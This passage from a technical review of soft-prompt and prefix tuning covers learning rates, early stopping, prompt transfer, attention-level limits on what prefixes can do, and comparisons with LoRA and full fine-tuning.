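"Prefix-Tuning: Optimizing Continuous Prompts for Generation" doesn't explain why generating the prefix with a small network helps training. One plausible reason is that the network links the parts of the prefix together. A change to its weights moves the keys and values at all positions and layers at once, so a virtual token that gets little attention can still benefit from updates driven by the others. Later work doesn't support using the network everywhere. P-tuning v2 makes it optional, and Lester and colleagues trained input-layer vectors without it. A developer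 can reasonably start without the network and add it if training the prefix directly is unstable.

### Why the learning rates differ so much

Li and Liang used a default learning rate of 0.00005, while Lester and colleagues used 0.3, which is 6,000 times as large. Neither group explains the difference, but much of it probably comes from which parameters the optimizer was updating.

Li and Liang used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Lester and colleagues used Adafactor. Both optimizers divide each gradient by an estimate of its usual size, so a trained number moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. With a learning rate of 0.3, a number in an embedding can move by 0.5 in two steps, while moving that far with 5e-5 would take 10,000 steps in the same direction. Lester and colleagues changed the embeddings directly and drew their random starting values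 from a range only 1 wide, so such a low rate would have left the prompt almost where it started.

Li and Liang's optimizer changed the weights of the extra network, where small changes to many weights add up in the output. Suppose the last matrix of that network receives 512 inputs of size 1. If every weight moves by 5e-5 in the helpful direction, the output moves by 512 × 0.00005, or about 0.026, in a single step. The prefix can therefore move by hundreds of times the learning rate in each step. Li and Liang used almost the same rates for full fine-tuning, between 1e-5 and 5e-5, which is consistent with this explanation because in both cases they were training the weights of a network.

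The remaining difference could have several causes. Keys and values inserted at every layer affect the output more directly than vectors at the input, so they may need smaller steps. The models, tasks and prompt lengths also differed, and no experiment separates these effects. A learning rate is only meaningful for a given method and optimizer. For example, copying 5e-5 from a prefix-tuning recipe into a program that trains input vectors directly would probably leave the prompt barely trained.

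More recent training setups for input-layer vectors use learning rates between these two, though all are well above Li and Liang's. *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* uses a rate of 0.001 for 100 virtual tokens. The table compares four complete settings.

| Recipe | What the optimizer changes | Virtual tokens | Learning rate | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liang, default | Network that produces the prefix | 10 | 0.00005 | 10 passes, batches of 5 |
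| Lester and colleagues | Input vectors | 100 | 0.3 | 30,000 steps, batches of 32 |
| *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* | Input vectors | 1 to 3 | 0.005 | Up to 5 passes, batches of 4 |
| Janusko and colleagues | Input vectors | 32 | 0.03 | 3 passes |

Lester and colleagues kept the learning rate constant. Li and Liang decreased it linearly during training, and the image experiments used cosine decay.

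### How long to train and when to stop

Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with 32 examples each, or 960,000 examples in total. That is about a hundred passes through the 9,427 training questions in BoolQ, and 3,840 passes through the 250 training examples in CommitmentBank, a SuperGLUE task. After so many passes, the last version of the prompt is not necessarily the best, so they used early stopping, scoring saved versions on separate validation data and keeping the one with the highest score. They also report their SuperGLUE results on the same validation data, so the scores are probably a little too high.

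Newer models seem to need less training. Janusko and colleagues made three passes through 9,615 examples, or about 29,000 examples in total, roughly a thirtieth of the total that Lester and colleagues used. The tasks are different, so this comparison can't show how much of the reduction comes from the model.

Developers should also choose between versions of a prompt by their score on the task itself, because the version with the lowest validation loss may not perform best. In the image experiments in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, prompts that started from the average of all vocabulary embeddings had the lowest validation loss on all nine datasets, but had or tied for the best detection score on only two. The loss depends on the probability the model gives each token of the reference answer, while the detection score depends on whether the model draws correct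 boxes around objects.

Scores on small validation sets can still be misleading. The same experiments used part of the ten labelled images to choose settings for Gemma-4-12B. The chosen prompts beat the comparison setting by an average of 11.0 points on those held-out images. On the full test sets, they beat the untrained model by only 0.8 points on average and made it worse on three of the eight datasets that counted. The search had mostly found settings that happened to suit a few images. Li and Liang faced the same problem when they trained on as few as 50 examples, with a validation set 30 percent as large. They drew five training sets of each size, trained twice on each and averaged the ten results. Averaging makes the evaluation of the method fairer, but a developer with only one small dataset still has to choose a single prompt from noisy scores.

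### Starting from a prompt for another task

A prompt trained on one task can be the starting point for training a prompt on another. The developer copies the old vectors into the new prompt and trains as usual. The two prompts must have the same length, and their models must have the same embedding width. In practice, both prompts usually use the same model, since the vectors are adapted to its weights. Lialin and colleagues describe prompt tuning as slow to converge and cite two 2021 studies that trained prompts on other tasks first to speed up training and improve the results.

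Some evidence suggests that prompts contain reusable information. Lester and colleagues trained a prompt to recognise duplicate questions on the website Quora and then used it, without further training, to decide whether two sentences from news articles mean the same thing. The prompted model was right 76.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.1 percent for a fully fine-tuned model and about 68 percent for always giving the more common answer. Janusko and colleagues tested their toxicity prompts, trained on customer-service dialogues, on a dataset of isolated statements about social groups. All the models agreed with human ratings better with the prompts than without them, though less well than on the original dialogues.

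Neither experiment continued training on the new task, so they don't measure how much training time starting from another task's prompt saves. It may also help less when the tasks conflict. A prompt trained to make the model answer "true" or "false" could be a worse starting point for writing summaries than ordinary words, because training would have to remove that behavior first.

Intrinsic Prompt Tuning first trains prompts for many tasks, then trains a network that compresses each prompt to a few numbers and expands it again. For a new task, the optimizer adjusts only the compressed numbers. According to Lialin and colleagues, the compression network for 100 virtual tokens in BART-base has 78 million parameters, more than half as many as the model itself. Training a network that large is hard to justify unless a developer expects to train a very large number of prompts.

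### A current recipe

Janusko and colleagues' method is a reasonable starting point for a modern open-weight model. They kept the written instructions and put 32 trained vectors in front of them, having also tried 4, 8 and 16. They trained for three passes at a learning rate of 0.03 and computed the loss only on the answer. They trained a separate prompt for each model and each type of rating, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

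They measured agreement with human ratings by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In all 12 combinations of model and rating type, the trained prompt improved on the short written instructions alone. With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, it also beat two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, which had only the short instructions. The main results use whichever starting values scored better on the test set, so they are slightly inflated.

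Keeping the written instructions alongside the trained prompt is a sensible precaution. When Janusko and colleagues trained prompts without them, the Qwen model did no worse, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's agreement on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. It is also worth trying better instructions before any training. Replacing the short instructions with the full guidelines for human annotators raised the Qwen model's agreement on toxicity from −0.398 to 0.757. The trained prompts did better still, but the full guidelines alone achieved most of the same gain over the short instructions.

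### How training fails

The most common warning sign is that the same recipe gives different results from run to run. Li and colleagues' survey of prompt tuning lists sensitivity to the learning rate and inconsistent results across starting values as current weaknesses of the method. The problem is worst in small models. Janusko and colleagues found that the standard deviation across three seeds was at most 0.015 with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model but reached 0.09 with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With random starting values, the small Llama model's bias ratings were so unstable that an untrained prompt could do better. A single good run with a small model is therefore weak evidence that a recipe works.

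Untrained vectors are a useful check. Janusko and colleagues put 32 untrained random vectors in front of the instructions, with ten different seeds. Agreement with humans sometimes improved, probably because the disturbance stopped the model from giving nearly every reply the same score. A gain over the bare model therefore doesn't prove that a trained prompt has learned the task, so the prompt should also beat random vectors.

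When convergence is slow, the training loss stays high for a long time. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) counts how many updates a prompt needs before the model solves all of a chosen set of school mathematics problems. Gemma-2B-IT needed 118 and Qwen1.5-14B needed 7. An additional loss term reduced these numbers to 62 and 4. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the gap, and the counts don't measure how well the prompts work on new problems. A learning rate that is far too low also keeps the loss high, so a rate ten times higher is worth trying before training for longer.

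When the vectors overfit, the training loss keeps falling while the validation score gets worse. Li and Liang saw mild overfitting with their longest prefixes. With only ten training images, the damage can be severe. On one dataset in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the frozen model scored 27.6 without a prompt and 5.9 with eight trained vectors. It is therefore advisable to include a prompt of length zero in every comparison.

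Repeating the training doesn't help when the frozen model itself is the problem. The clearest case is the original T5, whose three middle sizes never produced a valid label on many tasks and did worse than the smallest model. Lester and colleagues found little variation across three runs at each size, so an unlucky seed doesn't explain the failures. The models mostly copied pieces of the input or wrote nothing. Adding T5's special gap marker to the target answers, to match what the models had seen in pretraining, hardly helped. The extra training on ordinary text did work, and it took a tenth as many steps as the original pretraining.

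Some scoring methods would have hidden this failure. For the prompts without written instructions, Janusko and colleagues took whichever digit from 1 to 5 the model gave the highest probability. This always yields a valid rating, even if the model would have written something else. Developers who score a prompt this way should also let the model write freely on some examples and read the output.

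## Judging whether a prompt can produce the behaviour without changing the weights

When a soft prompt fails, a developer has to decide whether to keep improving the prompt's training or change the model's weights. The mathematics of attention and several small experiments suggest, as a rule of thumb, that prompts can select and combine skills the frozen model already has but are poor at adding new ones. The clearest support comes from very small networks. In a large model, it is often unclear which skills pretraining produced, so the developer has to test for them.

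### What a prefix does to one attention head

Without a prefix, position $t$ gives text position $s$ the attention weight

$$a_{t,s}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_s}}{\sum_{r\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_r}}$$

A prefix leaves the numerator alone, because it depends only on the query and key of the two text positions. The denominator gains one term for each virtual token:

$$a'_{t,s}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_s}}{\sum_{j}e^{q_t\cdot p^K_j}+\sum_{r\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_r}}=(1-\beta_t)\,a_{t,s}$$

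As before, $\beta_t$ is the virtual tokens' total share of attention, so adding the prefix multiplies every attention weight on the text by $1-\beta_t$. The new output mixes the old output, $\text{out}^{0}_t$, with the prefix values, $p^V_j$: $\text{out}_t=(1-\beta_t)\,\text{out}^{0}_t+\sum_{j}b_{t,j}\,p^V_j$. The same formula describes how a long prefix can drown out a short input.

Suppose a head gives two text tokens attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 1 and −1, so its output is 0.6. If a virtual token with value 2 then takes half of the attention, the text tokens' weights fall to 0.4 and 0.1, which is still a ratio of 4 to 1. The output becomes 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3, which is half the old output plus half the virtual token's value. Changing the virtual token's key would change how much attention it takes, and changing its value would change what it adds, but neither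 can make the head attend more to the second text token than to the first.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) conclude that a prefix can't change how a head divides its attention among the text's tokens. With one virtual token, it can only push the head's output towards a fixed vector, and the text affects only the strength of the push. Full fine-tuning can change the division of attention between two tokens from 4:1 to 1:4, because it can change the query and key matrices that determine the match scores. LoRA can do the same if it is applied to those matrices. The limit also applies to prompt tuning and hard prompts, since a prefix can reproduce the keys and values of either.

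Several virtual tokens can push the output in several directions, depending on which of them the query matches best. But Petrov and colleagues found that attention was spread over the virtual tokens in nearly the same way whatever the input, so a long prefix left most of this freedom unused. They suspect that this happens because each learned vector determines both how much attention it attracts and the direction of the push, and these two functions conflict. That explanation fits their version of prefix tuning, in which the frozen matrices compute the key and the value from one learned vector per layer, but it fits Li and Liang's version less well, because its keys and values are separate trained parameters.

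### Selecting a skill and learning a new one

To test how this limit affects whole tasks, Petrov and colleagues trained tiny transformers from scratch, so they knew what each model had learned. One model, with a single layer and a single attention head, learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91 percent accuracy. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85 percent accuracy, while a prefix with one virtual token reached 0 percent. The pretrained head attended to the smallest digits first. Full fine-tuning reversed this order, but the prefix did not change it.

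A second model, with one layer and four heads, was pretrained on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A separate prefix for each task, only one virtual token long, raised accuracy to between 90 and 98 percent.

Petrov and colleagues also examined the attention output at the last input position. Without a prefix, it did not indicate which task the model was about to do. With the prefixes, the outputs formed a separate cluster for each task. They propose that the model computes all four answers in parallel, and that the push from the prefix determines which one the next part of the network uses.

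The next test used a deeper model, pretrained on the same four tasks, with a prefix of 12 virtual tokens for each of two new tasks. The prefix reached 93 percent on sorting the digits and then adding one, which combines two of the pretraining tasks. It reached 1 percent on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A transformer needs only two layers with two heads to do this counting exactly, but none of the pretraining tasks involved counting.

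The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the failure. Petrov and colleagues repeated the counting task on a four-layer model, comparing the 12-token prefix with a rank-1 LoRA that had the same number of trained parameters. LoRA reached 92 percent and the prefix 0 percent. This LoRA changed only the feed-forward layers, so the model could learn the task without new attention matrices. A fixed attention pattern therefore can't be the whole reason prefixes fail at new tasks.

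These experiments are good evidence that a prefix can select a skill the model already has much more easily than it can teach the model a new one. But the failures in the deeper models don't prove that no prefix would work, because training may have missed one that does. Petrov and colleagues also point out that they mostly studied toy problems, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

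### What changes in deeper layers

The fixed ratio holds within a single layer. The output of that layer is the input of the next one, which therefore computes different queries and keys for the same text. Petrov and colleagues work out the effect for two attention layers with nothing in between. With one virtual token in the first layer, the output at position $i$ is $x_i=(1-\beta_i)\,o_i+\beta_i\,p^V$, where $o_i$ is the output without the prefix. If $H$ combines the second layer's query and key matrices, the match score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

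$$x_i^\top Hx_j=(1-\beta_i)(1-\beta_j)\,o_i^\top Ho_j+\beta_i(1-\beta_j)\,p^{V\top}Ho_j+(1-\beta_i)\beta_j\,o_i^\top Hp^V+\beta_i\beta_j\,p^{V\top}Hp^V$$

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The second term depends on the text at position $j$, so it can raise the score of some text tokens above others.

A small example shows that a prefix can reverse which of two text tokens gets more attention in the second layer. Let every vector be a single number and let $H=1$. Without a prefix, the first layer's output is 1 at the querying position, and 1.39 and 0 at the two text positions. The second layer's scores are then 1.39 and 0, which gives attention of 0.8 and 0.2. If a virtual token with value −3 takes half of the attention at every position in the first layer, the three outputs become −1, −0.81 and −1.5. The scores become 0.81 and 1.5, and the attention becomes 0.33 and 0.67.

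Prefixes can therefore change attention patterns in every layer but the first, though they still have less freedom than fine-tuning. A prefix adds terms that each involve at most one text token, and it only scales the term in which two text tokens interact. Fine-tuning can change $H$, and therefore change how any two tokens match. Feed-forward layers between the attention layers make the effects of a prefix more complicated, and no one has shown exactly what a prefix can make a deep pretrained model do.

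Wang and colleagues, who proposed PrefixMemory-Tuning, argue that the fixed attention pattern matters only in shallow models. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After removing the virtual tokens from the final layer's attention weights and rescaling the rest, they found clearly different patterns over the text. But they looked at only one example from each of two datasets.

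Wang and colleagues also made a broader but less direct measurement, comparing the internal representations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 18 with and without adaptation, using a similarity score that is 1 when the two match. LoRA left the similarity at 0.998. A prefix of 16 virtual tokens lowered it to 0.88, one of 32 to 0.82 and one of 64 to 0.80. They treat this as a close approximation of the change in attention, but it is less exact than that, because a prefix can also alter the representations without rearranging the attention over the text, by adding its values more strongly at some positions than at others.

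The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Petrov and colleagues had already derived that a prefix changes attention in the next layer, and the final-layer patterns are what one would expect from that. The open question is why prefixes often do worse than LoRA on large models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to competition for attention between the prefix and the text. They also found that LoRA changed the representations least but still beat the prefix on their benchmarks, so a large change inside the model does not indicate a capable method.

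Despite these limits, prompts can still do a lot in larger models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for example, input-layer prompts nearly always recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning. This fits the rule of thumb if reinforcement learning mainly made the models use existing skills more reliably, but the experiments didn't test whether it did.

### Why some theorems promise much more

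*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that changing only the soft prompt can make one transformer approximate a wide range of functions. These functions turn one sequence of vectors into another and are Lipschitz, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple $L$ of the change in the input. For any $L$ and any permitted error, there is a transformer that can approximate every such function, with a different soft prompt for each.

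The proof builds this transformer by hand. It rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, then numbers each function and encodes that number in a prompt. The transformer's weights contain a procedure that reads the number and looks up the function's output for the given input. Even small cases involve an enormous number of functions. If the input and output are each a single number between 0 and 1, rounded to ten possible values, there are $10^{10}$ functions. With two such numbers as input and two as output, there are $10^{200}$.

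Petrov and colleagues prove a similar result for one virtual token. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question. A hard prompt of one token can select at most $V$ of these assignments, while one virtual token can select any of them in a suitably built transformer. The virtual token is a lookup table with one number for each possible question. The network only has to find the right entry, so its attention pattern never needs to change, and the theorem doesn't contradict their result about fixed attention.

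Both theorems have the form "there is a transformer such that, for every function, some prompt works". A developer needs to know whether a prompt works for the transformer they already have. That model was trained to predict text, and nothing in that training would make it treat a virtual token as an index into a catalogue of functions. The theorems show that the transformer architecture allows powerful prompts, but they give no reason to expect that a particular pretrained model has one for a particular task.

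The constructions can also require impossibly long prompts. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) credit later papers by Petrov and colleagues (2024) and Hu and colleagues (2025) with limiting how large the special transformer has to be. But when Meyer and colleagues put the embedding width of BERT-base into a theorem from the Hu paper, the prompt for memorising two short examples came out longer than $10^{10^{640}}$.

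Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study hard prompts whose length grows polynomially with the length of the answers. They prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer, even a specially built one, can use such prompts to produce every possible set of answers.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove a limit on what soft prompts can do. Given a one-layer transformer that meets some technical conditions, they construct two training examples such that no soft prompt of any length can fit both, because the two inputs end in the same token.

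The attention identity shows why. In a one-layer model, the query at the last position depends only on the last token, so it is the same in both examples and draws on the same mix of prefix values, apart from overall strength. Suppose a head outputs 0.6 for one input and −0.6 for the other, and the task requires the reverse. The prefix would have to contribute a negative number for the first input and a positive one for the second. A single prefix can't do both, however many virtual tokens it has. The actual proof uses vectors instead of single numbers and accounts for the feed-forward layer, but the conflict is the same.

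In an experiment with one such layer and vectors of ten numbers, lengthening the prompt reduced the error only up to a point. Fine-tuning the feed-forward layer brought the error almost to zero, and so did a rank-2 LoRA on the same layer. Fine-tuning works here because the feed-forward layer receives different vectors for the two inputs and can learn to treat them differently.

Meyer and colleagues criticise one of the technical conditions as unrealistic. It requires a head's value matrix to have full rank, but the value matrices in BERT-base have rank 64 in a 768-dimensional space. They prove a related result for several heads with fewer assumptions, and they extend it to prompts that need only approximate the right output. Their result still covers only one layer. With more layers, the queries at the last position can differ between the two inputs, so the argument no longer applies directly.

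Wang, Chauhan and colleagues have one finding about deeper models. Each attention or feed-forward block adds its result to its input. If the results for any two inputs differ by at most a fixed fraction (less than 1) of the difference between the inputs, two different inputs can never produce exactly the same output. A prompt whose vectors are small enough to meet this condition therefore can't fit a dataset that requires identical outputs for different inputs. This limit matters less in practice, because a language model can write the same word from different output vectors, as long as that word has the highest score each time.

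### How many arbitrary facts fit into a prompt

Longer prompts can store more, and Meyer and colleagues prove how fast their capacity can grow. They ask how many pairs of input and output a model can memorise through the prompt alone, when the outputs may be anything. The number of pairs, $k$, grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length:

$$k\lesssim C\,\frac{m_p}{m},\qquad C=\frac{\log(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)}$$

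$m_p$ is the number of virtual tokens, $m$ the length of each input and output, $r$ the largest permitted size of a vector, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. $L$ measures how much the whole transformer can magnify a change in its input. Above this number, the share of possible output lists that prompts can reach falls exponentially.

The proof is a counting argument. Nearly identical prompts give nearly identical outputs, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of clearly different output lists. The number of possible lists grows with every pair on the list. Once it far exceeds the number that prompts can produce, most lists cannot be produced by any prompt of that length.

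If $r/\varepsilon=30$ and $L=1{,}000$, $C$ is about 5, so twenty virtual tokens could store at most about 20 pairs of length 5. These values are only illustrative. A deep network may magnify changes far more, which would raise the limit, but training may not get near it.

Meyer and colleagues prove a second limit, which holds even for infinitely long prompts but is so high that it matters little in practice. It is roughly $(2Lr)^d$ pairs, where $d$ is the embedding width. If $r=30$, about the size of the largest embedded vectors in BERT-base, the limit is more than $10^{1300}$ pairs even with $L=1$.

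The linear limit matters most for tasks that consist of unrelated facts, such as a list of customer numbers and names, and much less for rules. "Answer in French" applies to an unlimited number of inputs, but a model that knows French needs very little information to follow it. A general way of behaving may therefore fit into a few virtual tokens, while a model that has to learn many new facts will probably need a long prompt or changed weights.

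### The coin experiments

The attention identity describes what a prompt does inside the network. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from what the network learned to predict. A model trained on sequences from many different sources does best if it works out from the context which source it is dealing with. In the ideal case, it behaves like a Bayesian predictor:

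$$P(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\int P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,d\tau$$

The model weighs the prediction of each possible source $\tau$ by how probable that source is, given the sequence so far. A prompt is then evidence that makes some sources more probable.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with coin flips, because the best possible prediction is known exactly. In pretraining, each sequence came from a coin whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the best prediction gives the next flip a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being heads.

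The first target was a single coin with a 0.2 probability of heads. The ideal predictor for this coin always gives 0.2, whatever the flips. A hard prompt of six flips with one head starts the pretrained predictor close to that, at 2/8 = 0.25. But if the next five flips are all heads, the estimate jumps to 7/13, or 0.54. A prompt of 1,000 flips with 200 heads would keep it near 0.20. So a prompt can produce the right behaviour, but it has to be long if it consists of real flips.

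The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, with a probability of heads of 0.2 or 0.8. The ideal predictor starts with equal weight on both coins and shifts quickly to one of them. After six heads in ten flips, it assigns 94 percent probability to the 0.8 coin and predicts heads next with probability 0.76. The pretrained predictor gives 7/12, or 0.58. No prompt made of flips can fix this, because a predictor that starts with all coin biases equally likely always ends up with a distribution over them that has one peak, and this target needs two.

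Genewein and colleagues pretrained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step, and a transformer with one attention layer on sequences of 100 coin flips. They adapted the models on sequences of 50 flips from the target and tested them on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips, repeating the adaptation ten times for each method. They measured how much worse a model's predictions were than those of a predictor that knows the true coin.

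All prompts in the main experiments had six positions. For hard prompts, the researchers tried every possible sequence of six flips. They also trained three types of soft prompt. In two, each position was a vector of two numbers, like the network's representation of a flip before the embedding. The third was ordinary prompt tuning, with 128 numbers per position. The methods that changed weights were full fine-tuning, LoRA (in the transformer only), and training the input embedding, the output layer or both.

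| Target | Prompts that reached the optimum | Weight changes that reached the optimum or came close |
|---|---|---|
| One coin (0.2) | Prompt tuning only, in both networks | Most methods |
| Mixture (0.2 or 0.8) | None | Full fine-tuning in both networks, LoRA in the transformer, two of the embedding and output-layer variants in the LSTM |

For the single coin, six learned vectors thus made the network's predictions optimal, which no six real flips could do. The predictions stayed optimal up to the 50 flips used in training and got only slightly worse up to 200. For the mixture, prompt tuning improved on the untuned model but didn't reach the optimum, even with 25 vectors. The Bayesian argument strictly covers only prompts made of real flips, since learned vectors can put the network into states that no flips produce, but the experiment suggests that the limit for mixtures holds for soft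 prompts too.

Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random weights. These prompts came fairly close to the optimum for the mixture, although the predictions quickly became worse after 50 flips. In an untrained LSTM, soft prompts had very little effect. An untrained network has no learned prior about coins to update, so the prompt must have been using the transformer's random circuitry directly. The Bayesian account therefore describes only part of what a soft prompt can do, and the rest is not well understood.

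The limit also depends on what the pretraining data contained. If a model had seen only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins in pretraining, a prompt with equally many heads and tails would leave both possibilities open. Large language models are trained on far more varied data, including many texts that follow different rules in different situations. A behaviour that looks like a mixture may therefore be a single pattern the model has already learned. Genewein and colleagues note that it can be hard to say what counts as new for a model of that size.

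### A test for a missing skill

Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefix tuning to test whether a model has the skills a task needs. They reason that if the tuning fails, the model probably lacks one of them. Failure alone is not enough evidence, because training can also fail for the reasons that made early soft prompts unstable. A better test, based on their comparison with LoRA, takes a few training runs.

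The first test requires no training. The developer writes several hard prompts, with and without worked examples, samples many answers for each input and counts how often the behaviour appears. If it appears in a quarter of the answers, the model has the skill and the prompt only has to select it, as in the model with four tasks. If it never appears, that is only weak evidence that no prompt would work, because a good prompt can be hard to find. Yu and colleagues show that finding the best hard prompt for a given transformer and task is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently in every case.

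The developer then trains a soft prompt, starting from the embeddings of the best hard prompt. Before training, this soft prompt behaves exactly like the hard prompt, so a worse result on the training examples afterwards suggests a problem with the training settings. If prompt tuning gets stuck, the developer can try a stronger version, which trains a prefix at every layer. The developer can also test the same recipe on a task that the model can certainly do, because a recipe that fails there can't be used to judge the harder task.

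The next step is to train a LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters on the same examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 LoRA on all feed-forward matrices has 1,769,472 trainable parameters, exactly as many as a prefix of 27 virtual tokens. Each method should have its own learning-rate search. The comparison has to use new inputs, because the LoRA may have memorised the training examples.

| Result on new inputs | Most likely explanation | What to do |
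|---|---|---|
| The trained prompt works | The model had the skill, or the parts of it | Keep the prompt |
| The hard prompt works better than the trained one | Training or overfitting problem | Change the learning rate, stop earlier or add data |
| The prompt fails and LoRA works | The prompt can't supply something that the task needs | Change the weights |
| Both fail | Unsuitable data or loss, or too small a change | Check the data, then try a larger LoRA or full fine-tuning |

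The third result is much stronger evidence if the prompt can't fit the training examples after several attempts with different starting values and lengths. If the prompt fits them but fails on new inputs, more data may be enough.

When a prompt fails, the developer can also split the task. Separate prompts for each step can show which one the model can't do. Sorting and then adding one was possible because the model could do both steps. Splitting also works for behaviour that depends on the input, such as refusing some requests and answering others. The developer trains one prompt for each case and tests it only on inputs of that kind. If both prompts work alone but a joint prompt doesn't, the model has both skills, and the difficulty is in choosing between them. A separate component that picks the prompt for each input may then solve the problem without changing the weights.

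## Choosing between prompts, prefixes, LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA is the usual first choice for adapting an open-weight model, and recent benchmarks mostly support that choice. Soft prompts matched or beat full fine-tuning in several experiments from 2021, but they have performed much worse than LoRA on newer models. Some of those poor results seem to come from failures of training rather than limits of the method, so the published averages probably understate how well a carefully trained prompt can perform.

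### The results of 2021

Li and Liang compared prefixes with full fine-tuning on describing tables and summarising news. With GPT-2 Medium on the restaurant tables of E2E, a prefix scored 69.7 BLEU and full fine-tuning 68.2, although the prefix had only 0.1 percent as many trained parameters. Adapters of the same size as the prefix scored 66.3, and adapters about thirty times as large scored 68.9. On DART, which has 82,000 examples with tables on many subjects, the prefix scored 46.4 and full fine-tuning 46.2.

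Full fine-tuning was better than prefix-tuning at summarising. The XSUM dataset contains 225,000 BBC articles with short summaries, and ROUGE-L measures how much of the word sequence a generated summary shares with the reference. BART scored 37.25 after full fine-tuning, 36.05 with a prefix that had 2 percent as many parameters, and 35.05 with a prefix that had 0.1 percent. The amount of data seems to partly explain this, since XSUM has about four times as many examples as the table datasets. When Li and Liang trained on only 50 to 500 examples, prefixes did better on average on both tasks. Their average lead on the tables was 2.9 BLEU, and it shrank as the training set grew.

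Prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE only with the largest T5 model. Lester and colleagues found that, at that size, separate prompts for each task matched even a model fine-tuned on all the tasks together. Soft prompts beat hard prompts by a wide margin. T5-Large with a soft prompt outscored GPT-3 with worked examples in its input, although GPT-3 is more than 220 times as large.

These results did not show whether the method works on smaller models and harder tasks. *P-Tuning v2* claimed that it does if vectors are added at every layer, and the gains on BoolQ and SQuAD described earlier fit this claim. The paper's title calls the method comparable to fine-tuning "universally across scales and tasks", but the experiments were on language understanding and did not include writing long texts.

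He, Zhou and colleagues (2021) were less optimistic in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. In their experiments, methods that kept up with full fine-tuning on classification fell behind on summarising and translation. They also wrote adapters, prefixes and LoRA in a common form, in which each method adds a computed change to the frozen model's internal vectors. For a prefix, this is the attention identity from the previous section. Changing the attention layers worked best when very few parameters were available, but changing the feed-forward layers worked better with more parameters. Prompts and prefixes cannot change the feed-forward layers directly. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of LoRA, counts this as a disadvantage, since many researchers suspect that those layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

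### Inputs unlike the training data

The early papers also reported that soft prompts worked better than full fine-tuning on new subjects. WebNLG, another table dataset, has nine categories in its training data and five more that appear only in the test. On the familiar categories, GPT-2 Medium scored 64.2 BLEU with full fine-tuning and 62.9 with a prefix. On the new ones, it scored 27.7 with full fine-tuning and 45.6 with a prefix. In a similar test, Li and Liang trained BART on news and had it summarise sports articles. It scored 31.5 ROUGE-L with a prefix and 30.3 with full fine-tuning.

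With a larger model, GPT-2 Large, the prefix's lead over full fine-tuning on new categories fell from almost 18 points to under 5 (47.7 against 43.1). On GPT-2 Medium, adapters scored 48.3, higher than the prefix. The benefit therefore seems to come from leaving the original weights unchanged, which adapters and LoRA also do. Li and Liang suggest this explanation but leave the question open.

Lester and colleagues trained T5 on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, using either full fine-tuning or prompt tuning. They then tested it on six other datasets without further training. F1 scores on SQuAD itself were almost equal, at 94.9 for full fine-tuning and 94.8 for prompt tuning.

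| Test dataset | Source of the texts | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical texts | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The average difference is 2.0 points in favour of prompt tuning, but without TextbookQA it is −0.1. The gain on TextbookQA is well above the variation between runs, so it is probably real, but one dataset is not enough to support a general claim. Results on duplicate questions were also mixed. Prompt tuning did better when Lester and colleagues trained on the Quora questions and tested on news sentences. When they trained on the news sentences and tested on the Quora questions, it was half a point ahead in accuracy and 1.2 points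 behind in F1.

### How PrefixMemory-Tuning changes the prefix

By 2025 prefix tuning had largely fallen out of use. Wang and colleagues attribute this to competition for attention between the prefix and the text. Their redesign, PrefixMemory-Tuning, moves the learned part out of the softmax so that the two no longer compete.

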